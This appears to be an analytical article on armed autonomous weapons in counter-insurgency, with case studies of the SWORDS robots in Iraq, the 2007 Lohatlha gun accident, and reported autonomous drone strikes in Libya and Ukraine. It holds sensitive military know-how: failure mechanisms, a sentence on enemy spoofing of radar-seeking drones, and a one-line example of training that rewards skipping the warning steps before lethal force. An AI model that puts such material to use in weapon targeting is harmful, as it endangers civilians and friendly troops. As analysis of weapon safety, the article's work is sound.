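# Armed autonomous systems in counter-insurgency: how they can escalate force or harm their own side, and how that harm can be limited

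## How a machine can act against its own side in an insurgency

An armed autonomous system is a weapon, usually a drone, a ground robot or a gun on a fixed mount, whose software helps find, choose and attack targets. Counter-insurgency is the effort of a government and its allies to defeat an armed movement whose fighters live among the population. Armies have used armed machines in such campaigns since the early 2000s, mostly drones flown remotely by human pilots, and some officers and engineers have proposed giving software a larger part in the decision to fire. The worry is that these systems will use force against people or objects that no commander or operator meant to attack, which is called an unintended engagement. When the victims belong to the shooter's own army or its allies, soldiers call it fratricide, or friendly fire.

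A machine "acts against its own side" when it harms that side. The phrase does not imply that the machine intends the harm. For example, a short circuit in a gun's firing mechanism can make it fire on friendly troops.

Insurgencies make it more likely that an armed autonomous system will harm its own side. In a war between regular armies, designers can rely on uniforms, vehicle types and a front line to tell friend from enemy. Insurgents wear no uniform, and they carry much the same rifles as the local police and militias who fight on the government's side. Foreign patrols of a dozen soldiers walk the same streets and change their routes, so a map of friendly positions is out of date within minutes. A man with a rifle may be an insurgent, an off-duty policeman or a farmer guarding his house. Rules on firing are therefore strict, and generally require positive identification, which means reasonable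 certainty that the target is legitimate. That often depends on what the man is doing, which a camera captures less well than what he is holding.

### Who, or what, picks the target

Four terms cover most of the range. They follow, in plain words, the Pentagon's own rule on autonomy in weapons.

A person at a distance controls both the movement and the firing of a remotely operated weapon. The standard example is the Predator drone, which can fly itself for long stretches, but its crew orders the release of each missile.

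Once activated, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. Viktoria Kovalchuk of Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, described such a drone in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. She said the operator locks onto a target and software flies the drone the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer protects the target.

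Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone flies a preset route, detects emissions from air-defence radars and dives onto their source with a 32-kilogram warhead. People choose the area and the type of target before launch and make no decisions after it.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. Phalanx, a gun US warships use against incoming missiles, searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result by itself while sailors stand by to stop it.

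The label "human in the loop" applies to a weapon in a particular mode, though, and the mode can change. *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?* (Hilliker, 2010), a student paper by a US Navy officer at the Naval War College, describes the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun for the border with the North, as having one mode that needs human consent to fire and one that does not. If that is right, the gun has a human in the loop only while it is in the first mode.

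### One car at a checkpoint

Soldiers use "escalation of force" for the graded steps from warning to lethal fire when someone may be a threat. The term also means a rise in violence beyond what anyone intended, which often results from a failure in those steps. At a US or allied checkpoint in Iraq or Afghanistan, the steps were roughly those below, though details varied by unit and year. Suppose a car approaches at dusk at 50 kilometres an hour. It covers the last 100 metres to the barrier in about seven seconds.

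1. Signs, cones and lights tell the driver to slow down. A sensor can measure that he has not slowed. It may well miss that the sign has fallen over, or that he cannot read it.
2. Soldiers wave, shout, and shine a bright light at the windscreen. A dazzled driver may swerve or speed up, and software that treats every failure to stop as hostile will classify his confusion as an attack.
3. Soldiers raise their weapons so that the driver sees them. People understand that gesture from a person. A gun on a mast points somewhere all day long, so a machine can in effect skip this step while working perfectly.
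4. Soldiers fire warning shots. The driver may believe that insurgents are shooting at him and accelerate. A second automated gun down the road may register the shots as enemy fire.
5. Soldiers fire at the tyres or the engine. Here the machine needs to separate parts of a car, at night, with people a metre behind the aiming point.
6. Soldiers fire to kill, if they conclude that the car is a threat to life.

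Soldiers need not follow these steps in order. A soldier who sees a weapon aimed at him may go straight to the last one, because the right of self-defence permits it. Soldiers therefore have to judge when to skip steps, and a designer who wants software to make that judgement has to specify the measurable signs that justify it. If these criteria are too loose, the machine can kill a family on its way home, and if they are too strict, it can harm its own side by letting a car bomb reach the troops behind the barrier.

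Hilliker thinks a robot could hold fire longer than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier. Because it has no instinct of self-preservation and no legal claim to self-defence, it can wait until identification is certain, even while bullets strike it. That works for a robot alone in a street, but at a checkpoint the delay endangers the soldiers beside it.

Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, another Naval War College paper, raises the opposite concern, that people are too slow. In her fictional opening scene, a US destroyer in the South China Sea has less than five seconds before missiles strike, and its crew has set the Aegis air-defence system to wait for permission. Montgomery argues that when sailors have so little time and are torn between defending themselves and sparing non-combatants, trustworthy automation could serve both duties better. Her case is persuasive for missiles,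 which are easy to identify because very little else approaches a warship at three times the speed of sound. It applies poorly to a checkpoint, where a car with a bomb in the boot looks like any other car and reacting faster doesn't help to tell them apart.

### Four routes to harm

The simplest way a machine can act against its own side is through a mechanical or software fault that makes it fire, keep firing or move without a command. Hilliker repeats a survey figure from the defence analyst Peter Singer, that 4 per cent of American factories with robots had suffered a "major robotic accident". The figure is of little use for estimating the risk from weapons, though a patrol cannot fence off its robots as a factory can. A software defect is also a shared fault, present in every gun that runs the program, so many units can fail together, whereas a tired soldier's mistake is his alone. Engineers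 try to contain faults by building in a safe state, the condition that a machine enters when something goes wrong. For a gun that usually means holding fire, which is safer for people in front of it than for those relying on it for protection.

Misidentification occurs when a working machine, or its crew, is wrong about what the machine has detected. Aircraft can partly address this with identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query to which a friendly aircraft can send a reply proving that it is friendly. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, since its equipment may be broken or absent, and a village militiaman has no such equipment. Hilliker's main example comes from a naval confrontation rather than an insurgency. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz. According to Hilliker, the ship's Aegis system classified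 the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and the crew consented because the system seemed too advanced to doubt. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The US Navy's own inquiry instead concluded that the ship's equipment had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members under stress reported it descending. The case is therefore weaker evidence against automated identification than Hilliker suggests, but it is good evidence that a human in the loop does not guarantee a correct identification.

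Enemies can also interfere with a machine by jamming its control link, feeding false signals to its sensors or capturing it. Not all jamming comes from the enemy. Hilliker cites Singer's interviews with operators of three different robots who lost control of them through electromagnetic interference, possibly from mobile phones or the army's own jammers against roadside bombs. Some robots stop when this happens, while others "drive off the road, come back at you, spin around". As an example of deception, Hilliker imagines an enemy fixing radar emitters to hospitals and school buses so that a Harpy that is working properly dives onto them.

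A machine can also harm its own side when its goal is badly specified, so that it follows its instructions but the instructions leave something out. Suppose an army sets a sentry gun to stop anyone with a rifle from coming within 200 metres of the fence. When armed allied police arrive for the night shift, the software correctly detects people and rifles, and the gun fires. Tests of the separate parts would find no defect, because each part worked correctly. Training can create the same problem in systems that learn. If developers train software on a score that counts attackers stopped and gives no credit for warnings, training will favour behaviour that skips the steps before lethal force, because those steps take time and add nothing to the score.

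### How one error grows

A burst of fire at a checkpoint usually leads to further harm. A patrol two streets away that cannot tell where the shooting is coming from may fire back. Allied policemen who have lost a colleague to a coalition gun may shoot at coalition troops or desert. Relatives of dead civilians may seek revenge, and neighbours may stop reporting buried bombs.

American officers speak of the "strategic corporal", a junior soldier whose decision, right or wrong, can affect a whole campaign because the campaign depends on popular support and somebody nearby has a camera. Hilliker calls an armed autonomous robot a new breed of corporal, which faces the same decisions and "will eventually kill the wrong guy, either a friendly or a civilian". Enemy propagandists will then have a story about an American robot that went rogue. Insurgents might also cause such a death deliberately.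 Hilliker cites a fictional scenario by David Bigelow in which they provoke a robot into shooting and send a volunteer into its line of fire at the last moment. An investigation eventually uncovers the trick, but by then the United Nations has opened an inquiry and the army has taken all its robots out of use.

He argues that robots save soldiers' lives but risk political damage. He therefore advises commanders to use autonomous robots where saving soldiers matters more, as in total war, and to keep a human in the loop in counter-insurgency, where sparing civilians matters more.

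Hilliker's conclusion about this trade depends on a premise he supports only thinly, that a robot's error does more strategic damage than a soldier's. He cites some expert opinion and a survey by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, in which respondents did not find lethal force by autonomous systems acceptable. His two historical examples of strategic damage are the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, both committed by people. They support Arkin's own position at least as well, since Arkin holds that machines without anger or a wish for revenge could avoid such crimes. Hilliker answers that better machines will reduce wrongful killing but not eliminate it, which is true of soldiers too. A stronger argument would have been that robots of the same type can share a fault. After a software failure an army has reason to suspect every robot of that type, whereas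 it can court-martial a corporal and keep the rest of the battalion on duty.

### How far target selection by machine has gone

Hilliker wrote about a kind of robot that mostly did not exist at the time. Since then, three much-discussed reports have described drones that picked their own human or civilian targets, but none of the three came from an insurgency.

The oldest case concerns Libya, where two organised forces were fighting a civil war with artillery and supply convoys. The UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes the government side's 2020 offensive. One paragraph, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints, states that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. It names the Turkish-made Kargu-2 as a lethal autonomous weapon that needed no data link to its operator. But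 it attributes the attacks to remotely flown aircraft "or" the autonomous ones, without establishing which did what. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

Turkey rejected the account. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported the manufacturer's denial, and in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* the Turkish procurement chief Ismail Demir insisted on a clear procedure for "issuing the final order". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, judged it impossible to say whether the threshold had been crossed in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. A drone that only locks onto a moving shape through its camera is closer to a heat-seeking missile, and an observer on the ground cannot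 see the difference. Five years on, the Libyan case is best treated as unproven.

A Ukrainian trial of about mid-2024 became public only in June 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and struck without human input. The claim comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Nobody watched the killings through the drones' cameras. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying foreign reports, piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the developers inferred what had happened. The drones were instructed to attack any target within a set area, which UNIAN notes could lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths.

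The strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is the case with the best physical evidence. Kramer (2026) reported in The New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a small Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two other people. Human operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where, according to Ukrainian officers and investigators, its software selected the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. Wreckage from this strike and others in the city contained cheap Nvidia computers and no antennas. The module was unencrypted, so investigators could read which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise. Nearly all of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by a Russian news outlet in exile, notes that the photographs show two other drones,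 not the one that killed the three people.

Even if every detail is correct, Zaporizhzhia is a poor example of a machine exceeding its orders. People chose a civilian petrol station as the destination, and the drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks. The deaths therefore followed from a human choice of target and a navigation failure, and there is no sign that the software misidentified the student. Ukraine has run its own tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, against fuel stores and military equipment. Digital Trends reports that Ukraine's former defence minister said these tests had killed no civilians.

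Elsewhere in that war, Kramer writes, software generally takes over only for the final approach, after a pilot has picked the target. The war also has a front line, so an army that sends a self-targeting drone well beyond it can assume that none of its own soldiers are in the search area. In a counter-insurgency, the same area would contain the army's own patrol, an allied police post and a market.

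## The SWORDS armed robots in Iraq, 2007–2008

In the summer of 2007 the US Army sent three machine-gun robots, called SWORDS, to fight insurgents in Iraq. There is no good evidence for the story that made them famous, that they turned their guns on American soldiers. However, robots of this type had moved without a command, and the Army lost so much confidence in them that the three in Iraq sat behind sandbags.

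### A bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun

Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company owned by the British defence firm QinetiQ, made the Talon, a small tracked robot that soldiers used against roadside bombs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq* (January 2005), soldiers asked for a Talon with weapons, and the company and Army engineers built one in six months for about $2 million. SWORDS stood about three feet high, had a top speed of 4 miles an hour and could carry an M249 light machine gun with 350 rounds. An operator up to half a mile away controlled it with two joysticks and a video screen. The gun fired only when the operator pressed a button, so SWORDS was a remotely operated weapon.

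The robot was meant to go round corners and into buildings ahead of the troops. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) reported in October that soldiers also wanted to send it down hostile Baghdad streets to draw fire and reveal insurgents' positions. In August, StrategyPage had described a more modest job for it, as an armed sentry. A stray movement is more dangerous on patrol, where the barrel can swing towards friendly troops on any side, than on sentry duty, where the gun can face outwards with the troops behind it.

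The Army had planned to send 18 of these robots in the spring of 2005, but it sent three, two years late. It had also approved 80 more, but an Army spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) said a shortage of funds was delaying them.

### How the story of a mutiny began

In April 2008, an audience member at the RoboBusiness robotics conference in Pittsburgh asked Kevin Fahey, who oversaw the Army's ground combat programmes, what had happened to SWORDS. Popular Mechanics published his answer, and the blog opswarfare (2008) reprinted the passage in *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"*. Fahey confirmed that the robots had never opened fire when they should not have. His understanding was that "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move". The magazine itself added that the robot had swung round in the wrong direction and that the Army had quickly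 pulled the plug.

Within days, The Register had exaggerated the gloss in *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades*. The article is mostly a joke, but it attributes to Fahey the claim that a robot had apparently tried to aim at soldiers. None of the published quotations from him include that claim. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* said in its headline that the Army had pulled the plug for 10 to 20 years.

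Fahey had mentioned that span of time as a warning. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a 2008 article in National Defense magazine, quotes him more fully as saying that if something goes wrong, "it may prevent us from fielding an armed robot" for about that long. Popular Mechanics soon published a clarification making the same point. It added that Fahey had given no dates, so the movement could have happened before or after the robots reached Iraq.

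Foster-Miller called the story an urban legend. According to Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq Says Company, Human Masters Safe*, the company's spokeswoman said there had been only three uncommanded movements, all before the robot's safety certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, a burnt-out motor let the robot slide backwards down a hill. Strange Horizons, an online science-fiction magazine that quotes the company's press release, says instead that this motor shut itself down to avoid overheating. It also reports that the company claimed to have resolved all three problems, whereas Gizmodo thought nobody could do much about the motor.

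### Turret or chassis, before Iraq or in it

Two further accounts make it less clear what happened. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a Naval War College paper by a US Army officer, quotes in full an official statement by Duane Gotvald, deputy manager of the military's robotics project office. Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson wrote in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots* that a robot had moved by itself in front of senior officers at a demonstration.

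| Account | What moved | When | What became of the robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahey's talk, as Magnuson reported it in 2008 | The turret | No date | Technical concerns halted their use |
| Foster-Miller's reply, in Gizmodo and Strange Horizons | In one case the whole robot; unclear in the other two | During development in the US | Still in Iraq |
| Gotvald's statement, in Shay | No mention of movement | No date | In Iraq on guard duty, without further funding |
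| Magnuson, almost a decade later | The chassis | Shortly before deployment | In Iraq, fixed in place |
| The Register | The gun, towards soldiers | In Iraq | Out of combat pending upgrades |

None of these accounts comes from a soldier who worked with the robots in Iraq. Those from Fahey, Gotvald and Foster-Miller are the closest to first-hand, because all three spoke for organisations that ran or built the system. However, Fahey may have been repeating what colleagues had told him, and Foster-Miller had a product to sell. The Register relied on Popular Mechanics, which relied on one vague answer at a conference.

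It is fairly clear that the robots stayed in Iraq. Gotvald said so, and so did Fahey in a later e-mail that Gizmodo cites. Shay writes that the Army stopped the test before the robots fired a shot, but she then quotes Gotvald's statement that they were still in the country and in use. Holland Michel and Gettinger (2016) write in *The Drone Revolution Revisited*, a survey of military robots, that they were there until 2009.

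It is harder to establish which part of the robot moved. A gun bolted to a robot moves whenever the robot rolls, so Fahey's quoted words fit a fault in either the chassis or the turret. The word "turret" comes from Magnuson's paraphrase. Foster-Miller placed its three incidents "a few years ago" and denied any since, which is hard to reconcile with an incident at a demonstration shortly before the 2007 deployment. Either the company omitted an incident or the story changed as it was retold. The uncommanded movements probably all happened in the United States, and nobody close to the programme described a soldier in front of the muzzle. An anonymous web catalogue, Artificial Weapons' *TALON SWORDS*, nonetheless states as fact that the gun pointed at US soldiers. It attributes this to a feedback loop, which neither Fahey nor Foster-Miller mentioned.

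### How a loose wire can swing a gun

Foster-Miller's reply, as both magazines report it, does not identify the circuits that failed, but motorised gun mounts commonly work on the same principle. The operator's joystick sets a wanted angle, a sensor measures the actual angle, and a controller drives the motor in proportion to the difference:

drive = k × (wanted angle − measured angle)

Here k is a constant that sets how hard the motor responds. Suppose the gun points at 90 degrees and the operator wants it to stay there. The difference is zero, so the motor does not turn. Then the sensor's wire comes loose, and the controller reads the missing signal as zero degrees. The difference jumps to 90, and the motor starts turning the gun even though it was already in the right position. Because the reading never changes, the motor keeps turning until something blocks it. A cracked solder joint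 can cause the same fault intermittently, as vibration opens and closes the crack, which makes the fault hard to reproduce in a workshop.

The robot that slid downhill had the opposite problem. On a slope, the motor holds the robot in place, so the robot rolls when the motor stops. If Strange Horizons is right about the cause, a feature that protected the motor made the robot dangerous. Cutting the power is a sensible way to make a gun safe, but a vehicle on a hill also needs a brake that engages when the power fails.

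Radio trouble can also make a robot seem to disobey. The programme's leaders told Noah Shachtman of Wired, in an interview summarised by Strange Horizons, that SWORDS had sometimes failed to respond to commands or carried them out up to eight seconds late. A robot at full speed covers about 14 metres in eight seconds, and a soldier standing next to it would not know it was carrying out an old command. Before the deployment, engineers made the robots act only on commands that arrived promptly, and added a shutdown switch.

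The firing system was better protected than the tracks. According to Strange Horizons, the gun mount used encryption and needed a 120-bit authentication sequence to activate, which made it very unlikely that random radio noise would fire the gun. The Talon chassis underneath was much simpler. This difference could explain why the robots made unintended movements but fired no unintended shots.

A fault can swing the gun even while the operator is firing it properly. The M249 fires about 750 rounds a minute. If a runaway mount turned at 30 degrees a second (an assumed figure), a one-second burst would spread about a dozen bullets along an arc of some 50 metres at a range of 100 metres. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa and killed soldiers of its own side. An armed robot needs separate hardware to limit the turret's movement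 and to lock the trigger against a short circuit. Ideally, a third device would block firing whenever the gun's motion departs from the operator's command.

### Behind the sandbags

Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller vice president, told Magnuson in 2008 that senior Army leaders were uneasy about sending the robots on combat missions and had them placed in fixed positions. If a mobile weapon cannot move, he asked, "why not just put it on a tripod"? Magnuson later wrote that the battlefield commander, not senior Army leaders, had given the order, and that sandbags weighed down the chassis. In both accounts, the robots, which cost over $200,000 each, were used as stationary guns.

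Fahey said that after the turret moved "everybody lost confidence in it", but there were also doubts unrelated to the wiring. *Gun-toting robots*, a short magazine item, lists "involuntary movements" as only one of the reasons for the fixed positions, and points out that a child with a baseball bat could defeat the robot. Holland Michel and Gettinger quote an Army colonel involved in the programme who mentioned reliability problems but also said that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot". Quinn similarly said that the Army had no tactics for armed robots and, with only three of them, could not train enough people to develop any.

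Both The Register and Strange Horizons contrast this caution with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that stayed in service after 30 people died in test flights. The comparison is a little unfair to the Army. Shay explains that concrete and steel weaken a ground robot's radio signal so much that in a town its operator must stay within a few dozen yards. The operator and the rest of the squad are therefore well within the gun's range, and they cannot tell by looking at the robot whether an engineer has fixed the solder.

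Shay thought the Army was wise to stop, whether its reasons were technical or political. She argued that armed ground robots would make violations of the law of war more likely in counter-insurgency and would undermine the campaign. She accepted that such a robot could shoot back while its operator stayed under cover, but said that protecting soldiers is not the only consideration and that unarmed robots already scout buildings well.

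Fahey's warning nearly came true, even though SWORDS had hurt nobody. Almost a decade later, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the US inventory. Mistrust was probably not the only cause. Future Combat Systems, the Army's huge modernisation programme, included a larger robot vehicle with an armed version. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 after delays and cost overruns, and the vehicle in 2011.

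### What the hurry explains

Fahey blamed haste, saying the Army had developed SWORDS under an "urgent needs" request that sped up the work at the expense of thorough engineering. The chronology supports him only in part. Engineers had a prototype in field tests in Kuwait by late 2003, three and a half years before the robots reached Iraq in 2007. The robots were still in testing in January 2006, according to DVIDS's *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*, a US military news story, and they passed a safety review that year.

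SWORDS was rushed at the design stage. Foster-Miller mounted a machine gun on a chassis built for bomb disposal, so a sudden lurch that would once have mainly endangered the robot now endangered everyone nearby. Engineers could find and fix individual faults during later testing, but they could not easily give the tracks the protection that the gun mount had. The builders also had little guidance to follow. The Pentagon dated its *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) 27 June 2007, the same month that Shay gives for the deployment.

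Still, Fahey's remark is the only direct evidence that haste caused these faults, and wires come loose in carefully designed machines too. Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor* quotes Popular Mechanics complaining that nobody had explained the "technical issues" that Gotvald mentioned, or why the money had stopped. The case that haste hurt the robot's use is stronger. Soldiers can receive urgently requested hardware before anyone has worked out what they should do with it, as the colonel and Quinn both described.

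### MAARS and armed ground robots since

In June 2008, two months after the uproar, QinetiQ shipped the first Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System (MAARS), a successor to SWORDS. It had a larger chassis, a heavier machine gun and four grenade launchers. The brochure, as quoted in Strange Horizons, claimed improvements over SWORDS in "command and control, situational awareness", mobility and safety, but these are advertising claims with no explanation of how the improvements were made.

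MAARS differed most clearly for counter-insurgency in its ability to use graded force. It had a loudspeaker, a siren and a dazzling laser, and could fire sponge and tear-gas grenades, so an operator at a checkpoint could take several steps before using lethal fire. In August 2008 it demonstrated this in a staged traffic stop with a suspected suicide bomber. Its bigger gun created a new problem because the bullets fly beyond the range of the robot's sensors.

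Strange Horizons reported that the first MAARS went to Iraq for testing, but Holland Michel and Gettinger found that nobody had deployed the system by 2016. According to Magnuson, it worked properly in a mock village at Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, in 2010. QinetiQ describes MAARS on its website as "combat-ready", but this is a sales description and not evidence of use.

There is little public evidence of armed ground robots being used against insurgents in 2025 and 2026. Press reports in 2025 described Israeli forces in Gaza packing armoured carriers with explosives, driving them remotely into built-up areas and blowing them up. Those vehicles are more like large steerable bombs than robots that patrol with guns. Ukraine and Russia have both used machine-gun robots in combat, but against each other's regular armies.

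## The anti-aircraft gun accident at Lohatlha, 2007

On 12 October 2007, during a South African army exercise at Lohatlha in the Northern Cape, a computerised 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung sideways and fired along its own gun line, killing nine soldiers. The crews had switched their guns to manual, so no software was choosing targets. The SWORDS robots had moved without a command and hurt nobody, but the unwanted movement at Lohatlha was in a loaded gun with seven other crews beside it.

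### Eight guns in a row

Mosiuoa Lekota, then defence minister, gave the fullest account of the morning to parliament four days later. According to the record of the South African National Assembly (2007), eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, all facing north towards ground targets 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. Each had two barrels and a crew of four. The soldiers belonged to Battery 101 of an air defence regiment that had been at the training centre for a month, and this was their first day with live ammunition. Two days earlier another battery had done the same exercise, and each of the eight guns had fired between 500 and 800 rounds without trouble.

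Soon after firing began, the gun at the far right, the east end of the line, had a stoppage. Technicians repaired it while the other seven kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When the crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and one barrel fired a burst. The 90-degree turn had pointed the gun straight down the row, so the burst hit the nearest gun and killed or injured people at every gun beyond it. Lekota counted 15 injured, including the gunner of the gun that swung, who was being treated for trauma. The others had been facing north, so the fire came from their right, and some lost a right hand or a right leg.

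### The first reports

By then a different story had spread. The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun had jammed, that a shell had gone off while a female officer was helping the gunner clear it, and that exploding ammunition had then caused a "runaway". The article said that the gun swung through 360 degrees and emptied two 250-round magazines around a five-gun position, and that the officer tried to shut it down but could not, because "the computer gremlin had taken over". ITWeb then reported that the defence force was looking into a software glitch, although the army's spokesman had told another newspaper that he assumed the problem was mechanical.

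Lekota's account contradicts most of this. He described eight guns rather than five, magazines that hold 137 rounds rather than 250, and a single swing to the left. He did not mention an officer trying to intervene. The gun did jam, though, and somebody may well have gone forward to help with it, so the story about the officer could have come from the repair. In the South African National Assembly (2007) debate of 18 October, two days after the minister's statement, two members still praised the officer for risking her life to stop the gun.

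### How long the burst lasted

Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired "15 to 20 shots in one eighth of a second", which cannot be right. Hosken and colleagues put the rate of fire at 550 shells a minute, which is also the figure usually published for each barrel of this gun. At that rate, about nine shells a second, a barrel would fire one shell in an eighth of a second, perhaps two, and would need roughly two seconds to fire 15 to 20.

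Two other accounts describe the burst differently. The government's written text of the same speech, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), gives the duration of the 15 to 20 shots as "under a second". *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the mount swung 90 degrees and fired eight shells in two seconds.

| Version | Shells | Time | Rate this would need, in shells a minute |
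|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's speech, South African National Assembly | 15 to 20 | One eighth of a second | 7,200 to 9,600 |
| Written text, Lekota | 15 to 20 | Under a second | More than 900 to 1,200 |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | Two seconds | 240 |

The first rate is far beyond even that of Phalanx, the six-barrelled naval gun, which fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The second would roughly fit if both barrels had fired, but the written text also says that only one did. The third is too slow for a continuous burst, but it works if the two seconds include the time the mount took to swing. One barrel fires eight shells in a little under a second, which leaves about a second for the swing. This explanation is a guess, and it is also possible that 15 to 20 is the right number and somebody attached the wrong duration to it. Either way, the firing probably lasted between one and two seconds, rather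 than the eighth of a second that newspapers repeated most often.

The claim that the gun emptied its magazines is not believable either. Firing five hundred shells would have taken almost half a minute, even with both barrels. Soldiers under fire for that long would have turned, run or thrown themselves flat, so their wounds would not all have been on the right. The injuries Lekota described suggest that people were still at their posts, facing north, when the shells hit.

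### A broken pin

A board of inquiry under a retired major general, Johan Jooste, reported in January 2008. Semono (2008) wrote in *Lekota* that the board found a mechanical failure on gun 124, where "the interface between the hand-motor actuator selector level and the traverse gearbox broke" ("level" is evidently a slip for "lever"). Traverse is the gun's sideways turn. Press accounts described the failed part as a spring pin about the size of a matchstick. Engelbrecht reported that the board and the police had ruled out software and human negligence.

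The published findings identify the broken part but not the full chain of events, which probably ran roughly as follows. The third and fourth steps are inferences from how such gearboxes generally work.

1. Either a hand crank or a motor can turn the mount. The selector lever determines which of them connects to the traverse gearbox.
2. In manual mode the crew aims the gun at the target and clamps the barrel so that it cannot move from side to side.
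3. The pin broke, so the position of the lever no longer controlled the gearbox. The lever could point to "hand" while the motor was still connected, or while nothing held the gears at all.
4. Something then turned the mount. A motor is the likelier cause, because the gun weighs more than six tonnes. The recoil of one barrel, which sits off the mount's centre line, could also push a loose mount round, but more slowly.
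5. The gun fired while it pointed along the line. Its crew had just resumed firing, so the gunner may simply have been working the trigger as the mount turned under her.

The second step is the hardest to reconcile with the accident, because a sound clamp that was in place should have held the barrel even with a broken pin behind it. No published account explains why it did not.

When the army checked its 48 guns of this type, it found sheared pins in ten of them, a shared fault in hardware rather than software. If gun 124 was among the ten, the other nine had killed nobody, so a sheared pin was not enough to cause the accident. Something else about gun 124 must have been different that morning, perhaps the clamp or the power supply. The trouble-free firing two days earlier does not show that the pin was intact then, because a gun can evidently shoot well with a broken pin.

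The choice of manual mode makes the early suspicion of the computer look odd. In electric mode the gun has no clamp, and a computer keeps the barrels within boundaries that the crew has set in advance. Those boundaries do not apply in manual mode, so one of the computer's safety functions was out of use. As far as anyone has shown, the computer did not drive the gun out of its arc.

### Too fast for a stop button

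Suppose a supervisor had been standing behind gun 124 with a button that cut its power. Someone waiting for a signal needs about a quarter of a second to see it and press a button. Someone who isn't expecting trouble needs much longer. Drivers surprised by an obstacle, for example, commonly take a second or more to brake. If the burst had lasted an eighth of a second, it would have ended before the most alert supervisor could press the button. Even on the more plausible timing, a surprised supervisor would have pressed it at about the time the gun fired its last shells.

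The crews had no time to react to the shells. They leave the gun at well over 1,000 metres a second, so the first reached the nearest crew in about a fiftieth of a second and could have travelled the 140-metre line in little more than a tenth of a second.

The only warning was the gun's swing before the burst, which lasted perhaps a second. A supervisor watching only that gun, with a thumb on the switch, might have stopped it in time. But Lekota named one safety officer for the exercise, who had eight guns to watch, seven of them firing. A gun just back from repair may also move for harmless reasons, and recognising that this movement was dangerous would have taken most of that second.

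The same limit applies to any operator-supervised weapon, because it keeps firing until the operator reacts. An operator with a stop button is a good safeguard against a mistake that takes a minute to unfold, such as a gun tracking the wrong aircraft, but protection against a mount that breaks loose at close range has to be in place before anyone fires.

### Stops, safe arcs and empty positions

Steel end-stops would have been the cheapest protection. Richard Young, an electronics engineer who ran a South African defence company, told Engelbrecht that they would have kept the gun from slewing outside its arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems. The exercise needed only a narrow arc, because at 1,500 metres a gun that can turn ten degrees either side of straight ahead covers a strip more than 500 metres wide. The neighbouring crews were at 90 degrees, so a working stop almost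 anywhere between those angles would have saved all of them.

A firing cut-out is a switch on the mount that breaks the trigger circuit whenever the barrel points outside the safe arc. The gun may still swing out of the arc, but it cannot fire there. The switch needs to be separate from the traverse gear, or the same broken pin could disable both.

Clearing a gun for use after a repair takes more time. The technicians could have unloaded the gun, checked that the clamp held and tested the traverse before anyone reloaded it, though they might still have missed the pin. A stricter rule would have required the other crews to stop firing and take cover until the repaired gun had fired a few rounds. Stoppages are common, and this rule would turn each one into a delay of several minutes, which armies dislike.

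The layout of the line made the accident worse because the guns stood side by side, so one barrel at the wrong angle endangered every crew at once. If the guns had been staggered or separated by earth banks, the same burst would probably have hit one crew or none. Lekota said that the 20-metre spacing was "for instructional purposes", which suggests that the instructors wanted the crews close together.

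These measures are harder to apply to a gun defending a base against insurgents, who can attack from any side, because the gun may need to turn full circle. Its builders then have to block it from firing into the sectors that contain the barracks and guard towers, and somebody has to update those sectors whenever a tower moves or a patrol goes out.

### Doubts about the inquiry

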